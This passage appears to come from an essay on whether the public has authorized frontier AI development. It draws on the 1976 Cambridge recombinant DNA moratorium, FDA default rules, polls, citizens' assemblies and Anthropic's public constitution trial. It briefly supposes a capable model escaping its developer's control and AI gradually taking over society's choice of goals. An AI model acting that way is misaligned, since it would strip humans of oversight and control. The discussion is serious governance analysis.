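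A public body can make a real decision about a new danger quickly, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some worried that this recombinant DNA might create a new disease. Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that needed fairly strict containment, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

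On July 7, two weeks after the first hearing, the council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments but let safer ones continue. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business.

The board met for more than 100 hours, listened to scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial. The council extended the moratorium while the board worked. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead with more precautions than federal guidelines required. It also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks."

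The council passed an ordinance on February 7, 1977, seven months after imposing the moratorium. The ordinance applied the federal guidelines to everyone in the city, including private companies that the guidelines did not otherwise bind. It also created a committee to oversee the work and banned experiments in the most dangerous category. This was full democratic authorization, since elected councilors had approved an identified activity on public terms. Biogen still opened a laboratory in Cambridge within a few years, and the city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

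The comparison with frontier AI has limits. Cambridge had only a few laboratories to regulate, and a city council has far less business than Congress. The board could start from federal guidelines published that June, and in 1974 leading scientists had already agreed to postpone the most worrying experiments. That pause, a form of soft law, gave public officials more time. The council also did not represent the residents of Boston, just across the river, who might have caught any disease that escaped.

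The delay may have prevented nothing, because the experiments proved much safer than some people had feared and the federal government soon relaxed its guidelines. But nobody on the council could have known this in July 1976. The councilors had to decide who would study the scientific dispute, what could happen in the meantime and when they would vote, but they did not have to settle the dispute themselves.

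### Who has to wait?

Legislatures are often slow. The executive has been treating this as if it meant that a company may go ahead until they decide, but that conclusion also requires a default rule, meaning a rule about what people may do when nobody has made a decision.

American drug law shows how much the default matters. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, thought the evidence was too weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors in other countries discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so companies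 could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

Drug reviewers did not become faster in 1962, but from then on a company had to wait until they acted. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills differ in much the same way. Officials would have to step in to stop a release under FRONTIER, while under MONITOR a release could not happen until they acted.

The executive can defend going ahead by default by arguing that in a free country people may do whatever the law does not forbid. This is a good rule for most of life, because nobody could start a business or publish a book if they first needed a vote. But its main purpose is to stop governments from punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, and it doesn't mean that every legal act respects other people's rights.

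A better reply is that the critic is inconsistent, denying that public silence means yes but seeming to think that the legislature's silence means no. Neither silence is a decision, and until one is made, somebody must bear the burden of not having it. Going ahead puts that burden on people who never chose the risk, while waiting puts it on the firm and on customers who would have benefited.

The default also affects how long the decision takes. A firm allowed to operate in the meantime profits from every month of delay, so it has a reason to lobby for more study and keep its risk estimates private. A firm that has to wait will want to give officials the information they need, but opponents of the activity would then have a reason to stall. A fixed deadline can limit such delay. Cambridge's moratorium would have expired after three months if the council had not voted to extend it.

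If the deadline passes and the legislature still hasn't voted, it may be reasonable to let a firm go ahead with an ordinary product. But if the risk is extinction-level, the firm should keep waiting, because the legislature can still approve the activity after a long delay but can't do anything once the catastrophe has happened.

### When is a delay worth it?

Waiting can still be a serious mistake. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Others dispute this, since many of the missing drugs might have been useless, but how long a delay is worthwhile is still a fair question.

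A simple sum gives a first answer. Delay pays if

*fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > years of delay × benefit per year.*

Suppose the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of the product's benefits. If a review would cut its probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected gain is 0.005 × 1,000, or five years of benefits, so any delay shorter than five years is worthwhile. The table shows how the longest worthwhile delay changes with how much the review reduces the probability.

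| Risk without a review | Risk after a review | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 years |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1 year |
| 1% | 0.99% | About 5 weeks |
| 1% | 1% | None |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | About 18 days |

The fourth row is a problem for the critic, because even a large risk does not justify a delay that does nothing to reduce it. If officials spend two years arguing over definitions while the engineers learn nothing, the public loses two years of benefits and is no safer. Under these assumptions, seven months of review, as in Cambridge, would be worth it if it cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. If developers had to wait during the 18 months in the SAFE AI bill, that delay would need to cut the probability by 0.15 points.

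The result also depends on how valuable the product is. Suppose it is a medicine that would save 20 million lives a year, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The loss then equals 400 years of benefits, so a review that halves a 1 percent risk justifies only two years of waiting. During those two years 40 million patients would die, which is also the expected number of lives the review would save.

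### Rivals who don't wait

This calculation assumes that nobody else goes ahead during the delay. Suppose that only the first firm to run the process creates the risk. The imagined firm could cut its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by waiting, but a careless rival, whose version carries a 2 percent risk, might then go first. If the chance of this is one in three, the overall risk is 1 percent, the same as without the delay. If the chance is higher, waiting increases the overall risk.

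This is the executive's best argument against pausing alone, but it is weak against a statute, which would make domestic rivals wait too. It may also explain why some AI executives have called for slower development across the industry. A voluntary code would not solve the problem, because the careless rival is the firm least likely to follow it.

Foreign rivals are harder to regulate because a national law may not bind them and a treaty takes time. A legislature could reasonably decide to let a careful domestic firm go ahead because a reckless foreign one otherwise would. But officials would want to check that claim first, since every firm can make it about its rivals and profits if people believe it.

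### Who chooses the numbers?

The sum also leaves out who has the right to decide. Like a count of expected deaths, it is the same whoever bears the risk, so it can't show that the firm was entitled to impose that risk.

Reasonable people will also disagree about the size of the loss. If it equals 1,000 years of benefits, halving a single risk of one in ten thousand justifies only 18 days of delay. In the earlier example, a billion users each gain $300 a year. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is about 267,000 years of those benefits, and the same reduction in risk justifies a delay of more than 13 years. The executive would prefer the first estimate and the critic the second. Engineers can't settle which is right, because the answer depends largely on how people weigh lives against the product's benefits.

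Even if everyone accepted the estimate of 18 days, the firm would still lack permission to go ahead, but the legislature would have good reason to decide within that time. Cambridge's council went from its first hearing to a moratorium in 14 days.

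## Has the public accepted frontier AI development?

Cambridge's councilors voted on recombinant DNA research while only a few laboratories in the city were doing it. No national legislature held a comparable vote before companies began developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies released their products, and enormous numbers of people started using them. Anyone who thinks the public has accepted the risks has to explain what this use shows about acceptance.

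### A billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. It now has about a billion, or roughly one in eight people. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) is a Chinese account of an August interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It reports that he sees those users as support for his view that developers learn more about safety by releasing AI, studying accidents and correcting mistakes than by trying to foresee everything in a laboratory.

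Businesses have adopted AI too, but more slowly than Altman expected in 2023, when he thought GPT-4 would quickly transform the software industry. He now says he underestimated how long companies and people take to change their habits. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said AI could become a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and wealthy economies, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

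At Davos, Nadella also came close to claiming a social license. In PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026), he warns that the industry will "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy on AI unless it does people some good. His warning assumes that the industry has this permission now, but the permission he describes is for using energy. Someone could approve of using electricity for AI tutors in schools without ever having considered whether AI might kill everyone.

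Some defenders of the industry go further than Nadella and say that using AI proves consent to what the big companies are doing. Samuel (2024, *Objection 1*) replies that many users don't know the real harms, and that some use AI only because they fear falling behind at work. But pressure alone doesn't rule out consent, since most people take jobs partly because they need the money and still consent to the work.

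Samuel's better argument is that using a chatbot doesn't amount to agreeing to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. Several companies want to build AGI, but a parent who asks a chatbot for a grocery list has agreed only to use a chatbot. Nobody has asked her about AGI, and her subscription is not consent from the seven billion people who don't use ChatGPT.

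### Time to adapt and object

OpenAI's argument is more careful than the one Samuel attacks. OpenAI calls its strategy iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models and learning from how people use each one. The company adopted this strategy after holding back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, a worry Altman now calls misplaced.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that if AI improves in steps, people can experience its benefits and harms for themselves, governments can write rules, and society can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low." A company that developed AGI in secret and released it all at once would give people no such chance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that the world's experience with one model helps developers make the next one safer.

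This is a serious argument for provisional permission, and it fits Collingridge's preference for mistakes that are easy to fix. It works for many harms from chatbots. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, users and doctors can notice, and the company can change the model within days.

The argument from public acceptance works less well for a catastrophe that a later model might cause. A billion safe conversations with today's model are good evidence about that model, but OpenAI itself cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a new ability makes the next model dangerous, people will have decided not to object before they had any experience of that ability.

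Some of the danger may also come before release. Companies now use their best models to help build better ones, and the public can't see this work. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That work may begin before customers have tried the new model.

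Gradual release gives society time to respond only if developers wait for the response. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model every three months, and a public body takes seven months to decide about one of them, as long as Cambridge took to make its decision. Two more models will have come out before the body votes, or six if it takes 18 months.

OpenAI does not present release as a replacement for a public decision. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes" and not only by AI labs. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls for public consultation on major decisions, but it also says that OpenAI does not think it possible or desirable for society to stop AGI's development forever. The public may therefore help decide how and how fast AGI is developed, and perhaps pause it for a while, but OpenAI has already ruled out a permanent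 stop.

### If AI is a normal technology

All this matters less if frontier AI carries no special danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

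Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by businesses and consumers. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because, although methods may improve quickly, people reorganize their work slowly. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. To prepare for catastrophic risks, they would mainly make society more resilient. They think drastic measures against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

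If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the history of cars and refrigerators is a fair guide to AI, though they are not making an argument about consent. Harm would arrive gradually, survivors could correct it, and demanding a public decision before each new model would look excessive. Even then, public use alone would not settle every question, since legislatures, courts and voters also shaped the car.

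Altman's admission about slow adoption supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI's recent achievements do not refute that view, because it allows for fast progress in methods. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. If a very capable model escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a new disease, slow adoption by most companies would not prevent the harm.

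Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. A median is a reasonable basis for planning schools or factories, but catastrophic risk depends on unlikely outcomes. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that AI is a normal technology with no chance of causing extinction, and thinks the chance is 10 percent if it isn't. The overall risk is then 1 percent, or 80 million expected deaths. An official who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore still have to decide whether to authorize a catastrophic-risk activity.

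### The demand for a green light

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal made an early case that the public should have been asked first. They complain that public debate had been only about guardrails, meaning ways to make AI less harmful, and call for a "democratic greenlight," a public decision about whether to build AGI at all.

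They argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign, and that AGI could reshape their economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Whether AGI arrives is a choice, as it was with human cloning. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice, and no board of directors can represent everyone whose life will change.

Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites input still sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. When the public's interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars of investment, they expect the return to take priority. So even a public that said yes to AGI would need strong oversight and probably a publicly funded alternative to the private labs.

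They also think that AGI could end democracy without killing anyone. If AI governs better than people do, voters will be tempted to give it one task after another, until it is choosing society's goals as well as pursuing them. Making AI controllable would not prevent this if people stopped using the controls.

Lazar and Pascal are too quick to call private development of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic." Private companies also developed personal computers, which changed everybody's life, and a democracy may choose to leave a great deal to private initiative. Lazar and Pascal make a much stronger argument when they add that experts consider AGI a possible threat to human existence, because then the companies are risking other people's lives as well as changing their world.

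In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of the industry, imagines the head of a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company. Yet Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the chance that AI will kill everyone "definitely non-zero," and the work continues. Torres calls this tyranny because AI companies are acting without the public's permission and promising democracy only after superintelligence arrives.

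The fertilizer example works because most of the possible victims are not customers. A skeptic could reply that a chemist can test an explosive, while AI executives are only guessing and may have reasons to exaggerate. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly notes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. This is a good reason not to take the executives' estimates as fact, but it is also a reason for a public body to examine them, since people outside the companies can't otherwise tell an honest warning from a sales pitch.

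"Tyranny" is too strong a word, though. Citizens of democracies can still criticize the companies, elect new representatives and pass a law against superintelligence. Their legislatures are partly to blame for the fact that no such law has passed yet. Lazar and Pascal describe the situation better as a choice that people are making "passively, by default."

### Amodei's democratic process

In late November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said that a constant theme of his essays was the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes."

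In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

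In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei's position is inconsistent. Lovely says a legitimate process for such a transformative technology would begin by deciding whether to build it, and that Amodei has already made this decision for everyone else. Lovely's example is a project in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The participants could suggest changes to the model, but not that Anthropic should stop building it, and the company decided what to do with their answers.

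Lovely also finds a conflict in Amodei's timetable. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. When CBS asked in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he suggested some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, but said that this "would be the work of years." In a podcast that February, he had said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not now, because legislatures are so slow. If both forecasts are right, the technology will arrive before the institutions meant to govern it.

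The timetable is the strongest part of Lovely's case. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because someone can compete under the present rules while campaigning for stricter ones, just as a person can buy a product and vote to ban it. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this explanation. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei would impose on everyone, presumably because a company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up. Also, a government with the power to block training can do more than give input.

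But Amodei's proposals do leave out Lovely's first question, which is whether companies should be trying to build superintelligence. Officials could refuse a training run they found too risky, but nobody would ask the public that question. Such a process can authorize individual models at most. In civilian nuclear power, legislatures decided whether to allow the technology before individual reactors were licensed.

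Lovely writes that nobody voted for AGI, "nor would they if given the chance," but the second claim is too confident. If a company can't claim consent by predicting how people would have voted, its critics can't claim refusal that way either. Cambridge approved recombinant DNA research even though its mayor was deeply suspicious of it.

### What Americans say they want

Surveys can at least show which answer is more likely. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the results of a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The questions described worlds in which the technology works and, for example, nobody needs a job, and did not cover catastrophe.

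| Blue Rose Research finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

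Only 20 percent welcomed a world without work, and the other 15 percent were unsure. Teslo notes that Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI do what people intend, has put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. Teslo concludes that the companies are asking people to accept that risk for a future most of them don't want.

With a random sample of 2,000, chance alone would usually move these figures by only about two points, so it does not explain the majority for pressing the button. The meaning of that majority is less clear, because pressing a button requires no sacrifice and works instantly, while a real halt would need a law, inspectors and agreements with other countries, and would deprive patients and businesses of whatever benefits the next models might have brought. Critics also have reason for caution, since only 45 percent of respondents said that superintelligent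 agents should not exist.

A poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, offered respondents a more realistic choice. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only one of them could not say so.

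These answers are compatible with AI having a billion users. Someone who would stop AI from advancing could still keep her current chatbot, and she may like it so much that she sees no need for a more dangerous one. If use is common enough, some of the people who would stop AI must also be users. Suppose two-thirds of American adults use AI. Even if every nonuser would press the button, nonusers would make up only 33 of the 58 percentage points. The remaining 25 points would have to be users, so at least 37 percent of users would stop AI from advancing.

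People's use of AI shows that they value the tools they have now. The surveys suggest that most Americans dislike where the companies say they are going. These findings don't conflict, because one concerns current tools and the other concerns future development. An official deciding about frontier AI should take both seriously, but has little reason to treat use of current tools as approval of the companies' stated direction.

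These polls also cover only Americans. In Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Those respondents were also judging products rather than the risk of extinction. But a critic who treats American opinion as humanity's verdict is generalizing from one group to everyone, as an executive does when citing customers as evidence of public acceptance.

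### Forty-one local votes

Besides answering polls, some Americans have voted on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, voters considered 41 local measures on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the measures were in ten states and would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

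Unlike purchases or polls, these votes were public decisions about a specific activity. If anyone can grant the "social permission" to use scarce resources that Nadella described, voters like these can, and in most of these places they withdrew it.

But voters were deciding where to put data centers. Opponents of the projects talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident who is excited about superintelligence could sensibly vote against a noisy data center next door and hope that the company builds it in another county. Someone who fears extinction could sensibly vote for it, because the company would otherwise train the same model elsewhere and her town would lose the tax revenue. The results therefore can't show how many voters accept or reject the risk of extinction, and they couldn't have shown acceptance even if the industry had won every vote.

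Local refusals to host data centers might slow AI if there were enough of them, since companies need somewhere to build them. But this would be an odd way for a country to decide whether to accept frontier AI development, because each town would be judging the effect on its own water supply, and any effect on humanity's survival would be incidental.

### Could the public take its permission back?

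If the public has given the companies provisional permission, it needs a way to withdraw that permission. Torres urges readers to boycott AI, join protests and call their representatives. A boycott would reduce sales, but the companies can also pay for research with investors' money. Protesters can't easily block AI development the way a mine's neighbors block its road, because the work is spread over many buildings and much of it is invisible. And no one can recall a model after its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work) and people around the world have copied them.

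Disapproval may also not reach the people doing the work. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin agreed that people should be angry with him, but added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." He is one employee and was not speaking for the company. Still, his situation differs from that of the mine managers with whom the social license began, who met angry people every day and lost money when they ignored them.

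People may also not try to withdraw their permission if they think they can't. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei wrote in 2024 about the future of AI. Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of human progress, so a future with slower development or other institutions in charge never comes up. Barkett didn't study the essays' readers, so the comparison can't show that anyone became resigned to AGI. But if readers did, their silence would be even weaker evidence of agreement. Samuel points out, though, that societies have stopped or restricted technologies, including human cloning.

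The surveys and ballot measures suggest that many Americans have not given up. But they lack a direct way to turn their objection into a decision about frontier AI. The European Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, but that would not stop a company from training it in California. Congress could create the power to stop training, and several pending bills would be steps toward that.

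For now, the developers mostly restrain themselves. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. He calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is right if each company judges its own safeguards, but unfair if somebody independent sets the thresholds and can stop a company from passing them.

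The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. Landymore reports that Anthropic acted on its own initiative, not in response to a particular incident. People who worry about AI may well be grateful for the delay, but no American statute requires the company to ask anyone before it starts training in January.

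## Can a citizens' assembly stand in for a legislature?

Congress may take years to require AI companies to get public approval before they train more dangerous models. A company or a government could convene a citizens' assembly much sooner. In such an assembly, people chosen by lot study a question and then make a recommendation or a decision. If an assembly's approval were enough, the critic of the imagined firm could have a public decision within months, and the executive could no longer complain that such decisions come too late.

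*Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains that an assembly gives everyone a roughly equal chance of selection but seats only 40 to 800 people, so that the organizers can pay each of them for forty hours or more of discussion with experts and one another. Few voters in a referendum could spend that long on the question.

A citizens' assembly is clearly better than silence, because somebody asks a question and people answer it. It is less clear whether an assembly can give democratic authorization, because voters don't choose its members and can't remove them.

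### A stag hunt between laboratories

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they ask why the race continued after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed in September that it should slow down. They answer that there are two races. American companies fear losing to each other, while the American and Chinese governments fear losing to each other. The companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

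Landemore and Tang compare such races to a stag hunt, a parable of Rousseau's, rather than to the more common prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. If every hunter stays at his post, the party catches a stag and eats for days. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets a small but certain meal, but the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he chases the hare only if he stops trusting the others. The stag represents AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

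Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and thinks each is 80 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is only 33 percent, so it races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown. If inspections raised its estimate for each rival to 95 percent, the chance would be 77 percent, and the company would slow down without anyone forcing it.

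Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. But evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments would have no stake in the race. Its members could not inspect a data center themselves, but they could judge whether the inspectors' evidence was good enough.

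The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would not help, because a company that was sure its rivals would wait would have the best reason to race. Landemore and Tang think a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. But Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." A president who believes this would value the lead more than a shared slowdown.

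### What a global assembly could decide

In August, Landemore had described a fuller plan for consulting the world in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the questions with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

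A global assembly would include the people whom a national vote leaves out, so it would come much closer to the all-affected principle than a vote in Congress does. If it had 1,000 members allocated to countries in proportion to population, about 42 would be American.

The assembly could declare that nobody should build superintelligence, but no court could enforce this. Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although governments violate it daily. She hopes that countries that refused to take part would also lose access to joint safety research and favorable deals on chips. Such penalties could repair the stag-hunt argument. In the version where racing alone is worth 12, a penalty of more than 2 would make a shared slowdown the better choice again, if the others slowed down too. But governments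 would have to impose the penalties, and the governments of the leading AI countries are the ones the assembly is supposed to restrain.

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, is skeptical of global ones. It argues that they tend to produce recommendations too broad to carry out, and cites the 2022 global assembly on climate as an example.

Landemore's first stage also relies on AI companies to reach people through their products, so most participants would be users of those products. She admits that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this exclusion. That reply works for many questions about AI, but not for an extinction-level risk, because there might be no later generations to correct the mistake.

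### One hundred Americans and three constitutions

Frazier proposes a smaller body with a more definite power, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions like Claude's, and an AI company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them.

AI companies, research organizations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidate constitutions, but the Council would not write any itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, would check the candidates for gaps and risks and test how models trained on them behaved. If AI's abilities changed quickly, the Center could call the Council back early to consider amendments.

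Companies could ignore the Council by giving up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, since the contracts are lucrative and other large customers would probably want models that met the same standard. He prefers the Council to Congress partly because he thinks the many Americans who distrust Congress would automatically challenge whatever it decided. But they might also challenge a decision by 100 strangers, and elected officials would still have to adopt the purchasing rule that gave the Council its power.

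A random group of 100 can also fail to reflect the public's view on a close question. If 52 percent of Americans preferred one constitution to another, the group would have nearly a one-in-three chance of containing a majority for the less popular one. If 58 percent preferred the first, the chance would be about 4 percent. Matching the members to the population by age, income and region would reduce this error somewhat.

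More importantly, the Council could not refuse the activity. It would choose how a model should behave, which assumes that somebody will build the model. A company could adopt the Council's favorite constitution and still train a system that carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, for example because training failed to make the model follow the constitution.

### Anthropic's public constitution

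Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had tried something similar in 2023, in the project that Lovely criticized. According to Anthropic (2023), about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, helped pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on each other's statements and add their own, and contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They broadly agreed on most statements, although the software identified two groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles and trained a research model on them.

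Abiri (2026) reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary people can contribute useful rules without making a model worse. But the trial was closer to a survey than to an assembly, because participants voted on only about 34 statements each, or 3 percent of the total, and didn't meet to discuss them.

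Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to help train a model it released. But Abiri complains that the much longer constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the trial or use its lessons. He credits Anthropic with explaining its reasons for the new document at length, but argues that being open about a decision is different from having democratic authorization for it.

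### Facebook's votes

Facebook went further in 2009, after users protested a change to its terms of service. It promised to hold a vote on any proposed policy change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active users voted.

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached the level needed to make the results binding. In April 2009, about 665,000 people voted, or about 0.3 percent of Facebook's roughly 200 million users. In December 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, along with other changes. Some 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed the changes. But Facebook then had about a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1 percent, and the result would have been binding only if about 300 million had voted. Facebook abolished the votes.

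The turnout rule counted users who didn't vote as agreeing with the company. Most users had probably never read the policies, and some may have stayed away because they knew turnout would not reach 300 million. Frazier says low turnout doomed the experiment. An assembly avoids this problem by paying a few people to take part, but it can't show that everyone else would care enough to vote.

### The balloon that never flew

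Harvard scientists planned an experiment in solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, a balloon about 20 kilometers up would release at most a couple of kilograms of chalk dust and measure how it behaved. That amount could not have changed the climate, and the dispute was about where the research might lead.

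Harvard set up an advisory committee in 2019. The team planned to test the balloon, without releasing any dust, from northern Sweden in June 2021. That February, the Saami Council, which represents organizations of the Indigenous Sámi people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting. They argued that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and complained that the planners had not talked to the Sámi or to the Swedish government. At the end of March, the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without launching the balloon.

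Harvard had appointed the committee's members, so it was not a citizens' assembly, and it had no legal power over the experiment. But its advice mattered because the researchers had promised to listen and needed a Swedish partner to launch the balloon. The social license worked here as Cooney described it at mines, where local people could stop a project that the law allowed.

Harvard's committee could not stop people who had made no such promise. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released two balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government or the public. Mexico's government responded by announcing that it would ban such experiments.

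### How much power did anyone give away?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for comparing such processes. Their Democracy Levels measure how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process:

- **Level 0:** the organization decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public process informs the organization, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
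- **Level 2:** the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the organization vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically when a stated condition arises.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's trial as a move from Level 0 to Level 1. The other rows in the table apply their definitions.

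| Process | Who took part or would take part | What the result binds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | About 1,000 American adults | Nothing | Between 0 and 1 |
| Facebook's votes | Any user | Facebook, if 30% voted | 4 on paper, 1 in practice |
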